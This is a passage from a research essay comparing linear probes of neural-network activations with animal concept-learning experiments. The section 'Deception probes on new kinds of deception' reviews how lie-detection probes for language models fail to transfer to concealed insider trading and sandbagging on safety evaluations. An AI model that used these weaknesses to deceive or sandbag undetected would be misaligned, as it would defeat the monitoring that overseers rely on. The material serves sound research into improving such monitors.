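Every model had a consistent direction from two to three among digits and another among fingers, but in more than half of the comparisons the direction from one regime did not transfer to the other. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity.

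The successes at the top of the table need the same caution as Zentall's colours, because these directions may transfer through a visual cue that the regimes share. The regimes for dogs and horses differ in style, such as photographs and sketches, but a horse has much the same shape in both. Wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands. Transfer is also easier between some of the regimes for number. In one model, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, only dots and spheres shared a direction, and both show round things that cover more of the picture as the number grows.

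A result above baseline can also fall far short of full transfer. An encoder trained to label objects beat the baseline in only four of the 12 comparisons between number regimes. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, beat the baseline in all 12, but its consistency was only 0.08 to 0.29 between regimes, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. Across the 46 models, directions that were more consistent within regimes also tended to be more consistent between them, for every concept. Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

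### A lost direction and a shifted threshold

When Sonthalia and colleagues used these directions as probes, they took each direction from one regime but set the threshold using ten labelled pictures from the other. Without this step, a probe could have performed poorly in the new regime either because the direction did not carry over or because it did but all the scores had shifted up or down.

Three invented networks show the difference. In each, a probe trained on digits reads the first activation and subtracts 0.5.

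| Probe score | Network C | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 (training) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Digit 3 (training) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two fingers (new) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three fingers (new) | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy on fingers (%) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AUROC on fingers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Accuracy does not distinguish network C from network D. In C, the probe's direction still separates two fingers from three, and subtracting another 2 from the finger scores would correct every answer. In D, no threshold would help. If D's second activation is the one that rises for three fingers, the network has the information, but the digit probe does not use it. In E, the direction is reversed, so the probe measures something that correlates with three in digits and with two in fingers.

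Some algebra shows when each result will occur. Suppose the activations are a sum, h = n + r, where n depends only on the number and r only on the regime. The difference of means between threes and twos among digits is w = n₃ − n₂. Going from digits to fingers changes every score by the same amount,

w·(r_fingers − r_digits),

so the ranking survives and at worst the threshold is wrong, as in network C. If w is perpendicular to the difference between the regimes, this amount is zero and the threshold survives too. The direction can be lost or reversed only if the activations are not a sum of this kind.

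Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result in the opposite direction. For linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others, each activation must be a sum of vectors, one for each concept, with different concepts varying along perpendicular directions. The proof covers concepts with two values and assumes that retraining on another suitable set of combinations would leave the classifiers' predictions unchanged, which Uselis and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. Real encoders had this structure only partly, and those with more of it handled unseen combinations better.

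AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a fall in AUROC on new material suggests a problem with the probe's direction. But a stable AUROC can hide a loss that matters in practice. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt read by a probe for malicious requests. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance.

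### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Developers would like to use probes to detect when a language model is lying, even in situations nobody anticipated, so these probes need to transfer better than most. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested the probes on unfamiliar material in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

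Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used the same material with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to lie, and tested it on three other sets. They also trained probes directly on each of the three sets, which shows how well a linear probe can do on that set. The last column uses those scores as the baseline in the transfer index to account for differences in difficulty between the sets.

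| Test material | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the test material | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when asked to confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.83 |
| Reporting on a trade based on inside information | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.47 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.29 |

The middle column shows that the activations contained enough information to detect all three kinds of deception. The probe had learned the wrong direction from the role-play, as the digit probe did in network D.

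Yoo and Skapars then asked whether role-play could have taught the probe a better direction. They broke the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most, and searched for small subsets on which a probe trained only on role-play transferred well. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose by 0.22 on the insider-trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the test material to choose the components, so these gains show what is possible rather than what a developer could expect. When a language model chose 19 components from descriptions of what each seemed to respond to, without seeing the test material, the gains were 0.18 and 0.06.

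Even perfect transfer can be misleading if only the topic changes. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe that transferred between lies about geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1. All the examples followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. Changing only the topic resembles training an animal on red and green and then testing it on yellow and blue.

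von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier truth and deception probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the easier version, the true answers followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant and the false ones followed an instruction to play the character. A probe could do well by detecting the instruction. In the harder version, both answers followed the instruction to play the character. A further test pitted truth against obedience: the model had to give its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer did so.

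The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
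| von Klinski and colleagues' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe shows why one successful transfer test is not enough. The shared instruction barely affected it, but its ranking was nearly reversed (AUROC 0.032) when the true answer did not follow instructions. A score that far below chance means the probe consistently tracked some property of the answers, and the test's design suggests that the property was whether they followed instructions.

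The last probe's perfect score is weaker evidence of transfer than its score on the characters, because its training set included questions for which the model had been told to give the wrong answer, but none of the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect more cues to be found. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 on the characters under a shared instruction.

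### Whether a failed transfer rules out a general direction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that researchers have read too much into such failures. They trained probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes scored above 0.95 on their own type and transferred well to the others, but fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, it was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the request. A probe trained on all the types did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that the narrower training sets did not reveal them.

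They are right that failed transfer does not show that a general direction is absent. But success after joint training is weak evidence that the model represents the different kinds of truth in the same way, because the probe has already seen every kind. In network D, a probe trained on both digits and fingers could classify everything correctly by adding the first two activations, even though the two regimes share nothing. A better test would train the probe on all kinds but one and score it on the one left out. David and colleagues did this for malicious prompts, using 29 datasets. AUROC was 0.998 on held-out prompts from familiar datasets and between 0.81 and 0.92 on unfamiliar ones, depending on the type of probe.

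Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction w_A with the direction w_B of a probe trained on the new material:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the new inputs. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found nearly the same relationship across 24 datasets, including some that have nothing to do with truth. Neither the correlation nor AUROC depends on the threshold, so these failures are failures of direction.

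Some concepts transfer more evenly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect one kind of grammatical error often detect others. On average, probes were about 14% more accurate on the kind of error they were trained on than on other kinds when tested at the critical part of the sentence, and under 7% more accurate when tested at its end. This transfer is incomplete, but it is closer to complete than that of most deception probes.

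### Whether anything is new to a pretrained network

Critics might object that the first criterion makes no sense for a network trained on much of the internet. Such a network has probably seen digits, fingers, dots and spheres many times, often with captions that include the word "three".

Experimenters test pigeons on new items because the birds may remember which old ones brought food. A probe trained only on digits has not been fitted to fingers, even if the network has seen many of them. Similarly, the monkeys in Bernardi's experiment were familiar with all eight conditions, but the decoder was tested on conditions left out of its training. Transfer from digits to fingers is therefore still evidence of how the network arranges its representations of the two.

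Pretraining does affect the explanation for that arrangement. CLIP may have linked fingers and numerals because captions used the same word for both, much as Zentall's pigeons linked a red light and a vertical line that called for the same response. The direction would then track three across the kinds of stimulus that captions had connected, but might fail on others. To show that it tracks three more generally, a researcher needs stimuli that are new to the network as well.

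New combinations of familiar parts, like those of the four colours in the pigeon experiment, are the easiest unfamiliar stimuli to find. Uselis and colleagues give the example of a person on top of a cat, which is much rarer in photographs than a cat on top of a person. Ten properties with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations, so even a training set of 400 million pictures could cover at most 4% of them.

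Researchers can also invent the stimuli. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted the monkeys' task for language models, using nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" in place of images. In sessions where a model adjusted to a change of rules after a single mistake, its activations had more of the geometry that Bernardi and colleagues had looked for. The models had learned no useful meanings for the nonsense words in pretraining, but they may well have read about tasks in which the rules reverse.

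### Whether the procedure caused the failure

Matching experiments with pigeons show that failed transfer does not prove that an animal cannot learn a concept. Colombo and Scarf recount that early studies found no convincing evidence of a matching concept, which supported the view that pigeons learn only specific habits or whole displays. In 1997, however, an experimenter varied how often the birds had to peck the sample before the alternatives appeared. Birds that pecked it 20 times transferred fully to new items, while those that pecked it once or not at all did not.

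Another team later required 20 pecks but trained its pigeons with two stimuli instead of three, and was surprised when they failed to transfer. Two stimuli make only four displays, which a bird can easily memorise, whereas three make 12. When the team added a third stimulus, the pigeons transferred about as well as monkeys. Even then, both species could match a new colour and a new shape but failed with two new shapes.

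None of these failures showed what a pigeon cannot learn. Colombo and Scarf quote the psychologist Macphail's worry that there is no complete list of the conditions that might matter, so an experimenter can never be certain of having tried them all. For probes, these conditions would include the layer, the token, the fitting method and the variety of the training set.

Unlike pigeon researchers, probe researchers can check a failure by fitting a new probe to the material on which the old one failed, as with networks A and B. If the new probe fails too, the fault may lie in the network or in the test itself. Novelty can disrupt a network as well as a pigeon. For example, when von Klinski and colleagues had a conspiracy theorist give a true answer, they gave the model words that it was unlikely to produce.

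The labels may also be wrong. To test lie detectors, researchers often train a model to lie about something specific. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents new evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. In that case, a probe that found no lie would be correct, but the test would count its answer as an error.

But a researcher who blames the procedure after every failure and adjusts it until the probe succeeds is training on the test material. Yoo and Skapars avoided this by dividing each test set into five parts, choosing components on four and scoring the probe on the fifth. This protects against choosing components that suit particular examples, but the fifth part still contains the same kind of deception as the other four. To show transfer to an unfamiliar kind, they would have to choose components using some kinds of deception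 and test the probe on another.

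## Where the category ends

A probe trained to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of empty lawns might transfer perfectly to drawings and still respond just as strongly to dogs as to cats. Researchers have to test non-members to find out where the category ends, and the result depends heavily on which non-members they choose.

Suppose a probe meant to detect cats gives every furry animal the same high score and everything else a low one. It is tested on pictures of cats and 1,000 other pictures, ten of which show dogs or rabbits. Each cat outscores 99% of the other pictures and ties with 1%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995. If all 1,000 other pictures show dogs or rabbits, the AUROC is 0.5. Near misses, such as the celery and the climbing vine in the 1976 tree experiment, are the non-members most likely to reveal this kind of error.

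Random sampling rarely supplies negative examples that are close to the concept. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) searched language models for "expert neurons", single activations that separate sentences about a concept from other sentences. For each concept, they drew 1,000 negative sentences from those about all the other concepts. With 1,000 concepts, the negatives for "cat" would include about one sentence written about dogs, so a neuron that responded to pets in general could be counted as an expert on cats. Some neurons in the largest model were experts on dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs, and 42% of these were also experts on "animal". Fedzechkina and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model groups the four under "animal". It also shows that a neuron can count as an expert on "cat" by this measure while responding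 to other animals too.

### Pigeons, other birds and chimeras

In 1971, Poole and Lander trained pigeons to pick out pictures of pigeons. The birds' responses carried over to fancy breeds, which can look very unlike a street pigeon, and carried over less to other kinds of bird. The pigeons may have learned a category that includes all pigeons and only pigeons, or they may have pecked according to how many pigeon features they saw. A partial response to a sparrow is not clearly a mistake either, because the training did not teach the pigeons to exclude sparrows unless it included other birds as non-examples.

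Chimeras, which combine parts of a member of a category with parts of a non-member, help show which features an animal uses to categorize. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), in *Categorization of birds, mammals, and chimeras by pigeons*, rewarded five pigeons for pecking at line drawings of birds and not for pecking at drawings of mammals. They then showed the pigeons drawings that combined a bird's head with a mammal's body, or the reverse. The pigeons classified these chimeras by their bodies, even when they had never seen either animal before. Giving the drawn birds four legs did not significantly change the pigeons' responses.

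The body's most important feature seems to have been its tilt. The birds in the drawings stood at an average of 44° from the horizontal and the mammals at 17°. When the experimenters rotated new birds down to the horizontal and new mammals up to the diagonal, the pigeons could no longer sort them. If tilt had been the only cue, swapping the tilts should have reversed the pigeons' choices, but it only disrupted them. Three of the five pigeons also failed when plain grey replaced the detail inside the figures, so they apparently needed texture too.

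These pigeons reliably excluded ordinary mammals, but the boundary of their category differed from a person's. Ghosh, Lea and Noury (2004) write in *Transfer to intermediate forms following concept discrimination by pigeons* that people tend to classify cat-dog chimeras by the head. Their own pigeons mostly went by the body when the parts came from familiar animals, and showed no such trend when the parts were new. A probe's score on a chimera shows how much weight the probe's direction gives to each part, much as crossing a cue with a category shows the weight it gives to a background. The score shouldn't be counted as an error, because a chimera has no correct answer.

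### Cats and dogs in the prefrontal cortex

The nearest precedent for claiming that a network's activations encode a category comes from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. Earlier researchers had found neurons that responded to trees, fishes or faces. Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues pointed out in *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2002) that nobody had tested these neurons for sharp category boundaries, so the neurons might have been responding to how the pictures looked. Their experiment, first reported in *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001), separated appearance from category.

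The experimenters started with computer images of three cats and three dogs and used software to blend any two of them in any proportion. An image counted as a cat if it was more than half cat. A 60% cat and a 60% dog therefore looked alike but belonged to different categories, while a housecat and a cheetah looked different but belonged to the same one. The experimenters also checked whether the images changed abruptly at the category boundary, and found that neighbouring blends were as similar across it as on either side.

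Two monkeys saw an image of a cat, a dog, or a blend of the two for 0.6 seconds, waited one second, and saw another. They had to release a lever if both images belonged to the same category. They could not know whether to release it until the second image appeared, so brain activity before then could not reflect preparation for a particular response. The monkeys were right about 90% of the time even with 60:40 blends, and about 65% of the time with images that were only 53.3% cat or dog. They were still right more than 80% of the time when the head or the tail was removed, so neither monkey relied solely on one of those features.

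Freedman and colleagues recorded from 395 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and computed an index for each:

category index = (B − W) / (B + W)

B is the difference in the neuron's firing rate between a 60% cat and a 60% dog. W is the average difference between neighbouring blends on the same side of the boundary, such as a 60% and an 80% cat. Both comparisons cover 20 percentage points of blending, so a neuron whose firing changed smoothly with appearance would have an index near 0, and one whose firing depended only on the category would have an index of 1. Among the neurons that distinguished the images, the average index was 0.09 while the image was on the screen and 0.16 during the wait. An index of 0.16 means that B is about 1.4 times W.

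Average activity across these neurons differed between the categories but did not differ reliably between a 60% cat and a pure cat, even though those two are 40 points apart and a 60% cat and a 60% dog are only 20 points apart. Yet individual neurons separated cats from dogs with an average AUROC of only 0.59, which most probe researchers would consider a failure. The evidence for a category was that activity changed at the boundary between cats and dogs, which a high AUROC on pure cats and dogs would not have shown.

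Next, the experimenters retrained one monkey to sort the same images into three categories, each built around one cat and one dog. The two new boundaries were at right angles to the old one. In 103 neurons from the same area, the average index during the wait was 0.08 for the new boundaries and −0.03 for the old one. The images had not changed, so their appearance cannot explain why the neurons' boundary moved. However, this result comes from only one monkey and a new sample of neurons.

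Cromer, Roy and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Premotor Cortex Neuronal Activity Visual Categorization*, write that areas earlier in the visual pathway, such as the inferior temporal cortex, do not seem to represent category more strongly than appearance. A network's layers might differ in the same way, so a category boundary found at one layer might not exist at another.

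The equivalent of the second half of this experiment would be to train the network itself on a new boundary, or explain the new boundary in its prompt, and then apply the same index to the activations. Retraining a probe with new labels would not be enough, because only the probe's boundary would move.

### Steps, gradients and peaks

The responses of Freedman's monkeys changed sharply at the category boundary and little on either side. Pigeons' responses often change gradually. When Ghosh and colleagues blended images of the heads of familiar cats and dogs, the pigeons pecked steadily less as the share of the rewarded animal fell.

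A third pattern, called peak shift, occurs when an animal learns to tell apart two similar stimuli, only one of which brings food. The animal then responds most to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, farther from the unrewarded one. Stevenson (1966) rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but not at 574. Birds tested on wavelengths around 550 pecked most at 538 and 544.

The usual explanation is that each training stimulus affects its neighbours. Suppose an animal has earned food at 60% cat and none at 40% cat, and its tendency to peck at x% cat is

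100 × [e^(−(x − 60)²/1800) − 0.8 e^(−(x − 40)²/1800)]

with negative values counted as zero. The first term is the attraction of the rewarded image and the second is the deterrent effect of the unrewarded one. At 60% cat the result is 100 − 0.8 × 80 = 36. At 80% the attraction has dropped to 80, but the other exponential has dropped from 80 to 41, so the result is 80 − 0.8 × 41 = 47. Further out, both effects fade.

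The table compares invented examples of the three patterns with what a linear probe would produce. The last column gives the category index for each row.

| Percentage cat | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (pecks per minute) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Gradient (pecks per minute) | 5 | 13 | 21 | 29 | 37 | 45 | 0 |
| Peak shift (pecks per minute) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 47 | 30 | 0.67 |
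| Linear probe, score | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Same probe, probability of "cat" (%) | 1 | 5 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 99 | 0.56 |
| Same probe, label (1 = cat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe rows assume that blending two images blends their activations in the same proportion. The activations then move along a straight line from dog to cat, and the score rises by equal steps because it is a weighted sum of them. Nothing in this network marks a boundary, but many researchers convert the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which bends the straight line into an S and raises the index to 0.56. Reporting only the label produces a perfect step. Multiplying w and b by ten would make the S almost as steep as that step without changing any labels, so steepness can depend on how strongly the fitting method penalises large weights.

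Only the raw score can therefore show whether the activations change abruptly, and it can mislead if the training set includes blends labelled as cats or dogs. A probe with enough activations can then fit a jump wherever the labels put one, just as it can fit random labels. It is safer to train the probe on pure cats and dogs, then score the blends.

The score also keeps rising beyond the training examples, so an exaggerated cat would outscore every real one. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, taught volunteers to sort displays of coloured circles. Those who could apply a rule such as "bluer" throughout the test did best on the most extreme displays, while those whose rule fitted only half of the trials showed peak shift. Lee and Livesey interpret the continued rise as a sign that people are using a rule, and the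 peak as a sign that they are responding by similarity. A linear probe's score keeps rising because of how it is calculated, so the rise is evidence of neither. Lee and Livesey also asked how typical each display was, to check that people were not mistaking extreme displays for familiar ones. Typicality ratings would be useful for probes too, because a high score on an atypical item shows that the score does not measure how good an example the item is.

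A linear probe may be unable to pick out a category that has near misses on both sides, although an animal can learn one. *When time matters* explains that unrewarded stimuli on either side of a rewarded one should cancel each other's effect, leaving responses centred on the rewarded one. But if a network represents two, three and four as evenly spaced points on a line, the mean of the twos and fours is exactly where the threes are. The difference of means is zero, and no linear probe can pick out the threes. A probe trained on threes against twos would seem to succeed, but it would score fours even higher. The directions from two to three that Sonthalia and colleagues measured could likewise represent "more" instead of "three". Testing them on pictures of four objects would help to tell which.

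### Where the threshold falls

The point along a series where a probe's label changes depends on b, and b depends on the training examples. With the straight-line activations above, a probe trained on pure cats and pure dogs has its halfway threshold at 50% cat. If half of the training cats are 60% cats, their average falls to 80% and the threshold to 40%. Neither figure says anything about the network. (A change of regime can shift the threshold as well.)

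In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples, and the experimenters then presented intermediate colours to find the hues at which the birds switched from one sample to another. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* reports that these crossover points stayed remarkably constant when the experimenters repeated the procedure with different training colours. The boundaries apparently depended on the pigeons rather than the training set, although more recent work with monkeys found no colour categories that the animals shared. A researcher could likewise refit a probe with different examples to see whether its crossover point moves with the training average, which would mean that the threshold is arbitrary.

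### A step between 9 and 10

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested six language models for categorical perception, the effect in which people often find two sounds or colours easier to tell apart when a category boundary runs between them. Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. One formula for these distances was |log x − log y|, which gives 0.12 for 8 and 9 and 0.11 for 9 and 10. A rival formula added 1 when only one of the two numbers was below 10, which gives 1.11 for 9 and 10 but still 0.12 for 8 and 9.

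The rival formula fitted better at every layer in the main analysis of all six models. On average, it improved the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at the boundary at 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 at a similar boundary at 100. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the improvement was 0.32 at 100 but 0.02 at 150, where the number of digits does not change. Cacioli also reports no such effect at 15 or at the boundary between hot and cold temperatures.

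The models' activations change more across the boundary than within the categories, as the monkeys' neural activity did. Yet the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not correctly classify numbers as having one digit or more. Cacioli concludes that a jump in the input is enough to produce the larger change at the boundary, since "10" has one more character than "9". Freedman and colleagues had ruled out this kind of explanation by checking that their images had no jump at the boundary. Researchers who find a larger change at a boundary in a network's activations need to make the same check, for example by comparing it with distances between the raw inputs.

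### Vague concepts and human disagreement

The missing step between hot and cold does not show that the models lack those concepts. People don't agree on an exact temperature at which cold becomes hot, and many other concepts are just as vague. *VAQUUM* (2025) gives "a few" and "many" as examples of words with borderline cases. A direction for "many" that jumped from absent to present at 23 objects would represent the concept badly. Freedman's cats and dogs had a sharp boundary because the experimenters imposed one.

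For a vague concept, the researcher can instead compare the probe's gradient with human judgements. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) similarly recommends comparing models' answers with graded judgements collected from individual people, not with a single right answer. *VAQUUM* applied the idea to statements about how many objects a picture contains. Vision-language models followed people's ratings to some extent, but how closely depended on the evaluation method.

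In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used differences of means to find directions inside language models that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They tested the directions on new pairs of sentences. Some were near misses that contained exactly the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, even on the hard pairs. A pair counted as correct if the right sentence scored higher, so the test needed no threshold and could not show where a category ended.

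The comparison with people comes closer to doing so. Lepori and colleagues used each sentence's position along the directions to model how people had divided their answers among the categories. People disagreed more about sentences that fell between the clusters. We would expect this if the directions track vague categories, though a strange sentence might get a middling score for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

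A probe can correlate highly with human judgements overall and still get borderline cases wrong, because the clear cases dominate the correlation. Suppose the percentages of people who call six images cats are 0, 5, 40, 60, 95 and 100, and a probe scores the images −5, −4, 1, −1, 4 and 5. The correlation is 0.95, even though the probe ranks the two borderline images in the wrong order. Researchers should therefore report agreement on borderline items separately, and collect enough of them to make the figure meaningful.

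Researchers testing a concept probe also need to know how well people agree with one another. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measured agreement on which dictionary sense a word has in context, using κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With fine distinctions between senses, experts agreed with each other at 0.600 and with a leading model at 0.551. When similar senses were merged, the difference between these two kinds of agreement was no longer significant. If a probe, compared in the same way, matched the experts on the merged senses but fell well short of their agreement on the fine ones, its direction would track the broader category, and naming it after one of the finer senses would overstate what it detects.

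## Tests of relations between items

An animal that has learned a relation such as "larger" or "the same" should choose correctly even between items it has never seen. But an animal can often choose correctly without comparing the items, by using what it has learned about each one separately. Probes add another problem, because for some relations the probe can make the comparison itself.

### Choosing the larger of two

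Suppose an animal earns food for choosing size 4 over size 3, and the experimenter then offers it sizes 4 and 5. It will choose 4 if it learned "choose size 4", but 5 if it learned "choose the larger". Many animals choose 5, an effect called transposition, which Gestalt psychologists took as conclusive evidence that the animals were responding to the relation between the sizes.

In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence explained transposition without any relation, by the same subtraction that produces peak shift. Size 4 attracts the animal, size 3 deters it, both effects spread to similar sizes, and the animal chooses whichever item has the higher net value. If the attraction has a height of 1, the deterrent effect has a height of 0.6, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5, the net value of size x is

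V(x) = e^(−(x − 4)²/4.5) − 0.6 e^(−(x − 3)²/4.5)

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

This animal chooses between items without comparing their sizes. It chooses the larger item when offered 4 and 5, but the smaller item when offered 5 and 6 or 6 and 7.

A test close to the training sizes therefore can't separate the two explanations. *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior* (Kuenne, 1946) reviewed earlier experiments in which rats and chimpanzees made fewer relational choices as the test sizes moved away from the training sizes, until they were close to guessing. Kuenne then trained 44 children, with mental ages from three to six, to choose the smaller of two squares, and tested them on pairs one step and five steps smaller than the training pair.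 Children of all ages tended to choose the smaller square in the near pair. In the far pair, the older children still did so, but the youngest were close to chance. Kuenne's explanation was that the older children could guide their choices with a word such as "smaller".

Spence's account is easy to underestimate, as more recent work shows. In *Size is relative*, Brown, Hurly and colleagues (2022) trained 16 wild hummingbirds to feed from the larger or the smaller of two artificial flowers, then offered them one familiar flower and one of a new size, both empty. The birds made the relational choice on 45 of 64 tests, or 70%. Some tests paired the flower that had held the poorer nectar with a new flower even further from the better one in size. Brown and colleagues expected peak shift to leave the birds guessing on these tests, but the birds made the relational choice on 26 of 32. Spence's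 account also predicts the relational choice here, just as the animal in the table above chooses 3 over 2. All the new flowers were only one step away from the training sizes, so the experiment lacked the far test that would have challenged Spence's account.

Training on several pairs can also help distinguish between the explanations. Lazareva used circles of six sizes, numbered from smallest to largest, in *Transposition in pigeons*. Some birds learned to choose 1 over 2, 1 over 3, 4 over 6 and 5 over 6. Choosing circle 4 had always brought these birds food, and choosing circle 3 never had. A bird that relied on each circle's reward history would therefore choose 4 over 3, while a bird that had learned to choose the smaller circle would choose 3. Across the test pairs, relational choices became more common as the number of training pairs rose from one to two to four. Neither Spence's theory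 nor the existing relational theories predicted the full pattern of results.

A linear probe could pass all these tests even if the network never compared sizes. Suppose a layer stores the size of the left object in one activation and the size of the right object in another. The score

left size − right size

is positive exactly when the left object is larger, however far the sizes are from the training examples. A linear probe computes weighted sums of this kind, so it would transfer perfectly, but the comparison would take place only in the probe. To show that the network represents "larger than", a researcher needs other evidence, such as an intervention on the direction that changes the network's own answer about which object is larger.

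### Displays of sixteen icons

An animal's response to sameness is harder to explain by its history with each item, because an experimenter can show every item equally often in "same" and "different" displays. In a series of experiments that Zentall and colleagues review, Young and Wasserman taught pigeons to peck one button when a display held 16 copies of one icon and another when it held 16 different icons. The birds were right on 83 to 93% of trials with the training icons and 71 to 79% with new ones.

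The birds' accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters reduced the number of icons, though most researchers would have taken the birds' earlier performance as good evidence of a same/different concept.

| Icons in the display | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49 | 54 | 73 | 79 | 83 | 89 |
| Entropy when all icons differ (bits) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

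Almost all the additional errors came from displays of different icons, which the pigeons increasingly classified as "same". The last row of the table suggests why. Entropy measures the variety in a display:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the icons that are of kind i. Any number of identical icons has an entropy of 0, and 16 different icons have an entropy of 4. Two different icons have an entropy of 1, which is closer to 0 than to 4. A pigeon that had learned "peck this button for low variety" would therefore call them "same".

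Mixed displays supported this explanation. As the experimenters reduced the number of kinds of icon from 16 to eight, four, two and finally one, the pigeons shifted gradually from "different" to "same", and baboons did much the same. Most college students responded "different" as soon as any icon differed from the others, but about 20% responded gradually, like the pigeons. Zentall and colleagues suggest that people and animals may all judge variety but set different thresholds for responding "different", with most people setting theirs close to zero.

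These results are the main reason for testing animals with only two items. An animal that has learned the concept of difference should be able to apply it to two items, but pigeons find this difficult. Blaisdell and Cook (2005) describe an early experiment with two pictures in which the birds averaged about 60 to 65% on new pictures, with abundant evidence that they had also learned about specific items. However, the experiment with growing picture sets showed that pigeons can reach full transfer with two pictures after enough varied training.

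A probe trained on the 16-icon displays might also track variety, and AUROC on two-icon displays would not reveal it. Two different icons have more variety than two identical ones, so a variety direction would rank them correctly even if its threshold were far too high. Comparing scores across several displays would be more informative. If the direction tracks whether any icon differs, two different icons should score about as high as 16 different ones. If it tracks entropy, two different icons should score about a quarter of the way from identical icons to 16 different ones, and so should a display with eight copies each of two icons. A researcher could run the same test on a language model with lists of repeated and varied words.

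### Whole displays, if-then rules and the relation

Even with few items, an animal can learn to match in more than one way. With three pictures, matching-to-sample has 12 possible displays: three samples, two wrong alternatives for each, and two sides on which the correct picture can appear. Wright, in *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample*, divided the displays into two sets of six. Each set served equally often for training and for testing, and the birds later saw new pictures as well. The combination of tests separates three strategies:

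| What the bird has learned | Six training displays | Six untrained displays | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct response to each whole display | Correct | Chance | Chance |
| If-then rules ("if the sample is a duck, peck the duck") | Correct | Correct | Chance |
| The relation ("peck whatever matches the sample") | Correct | Correct | Correct |

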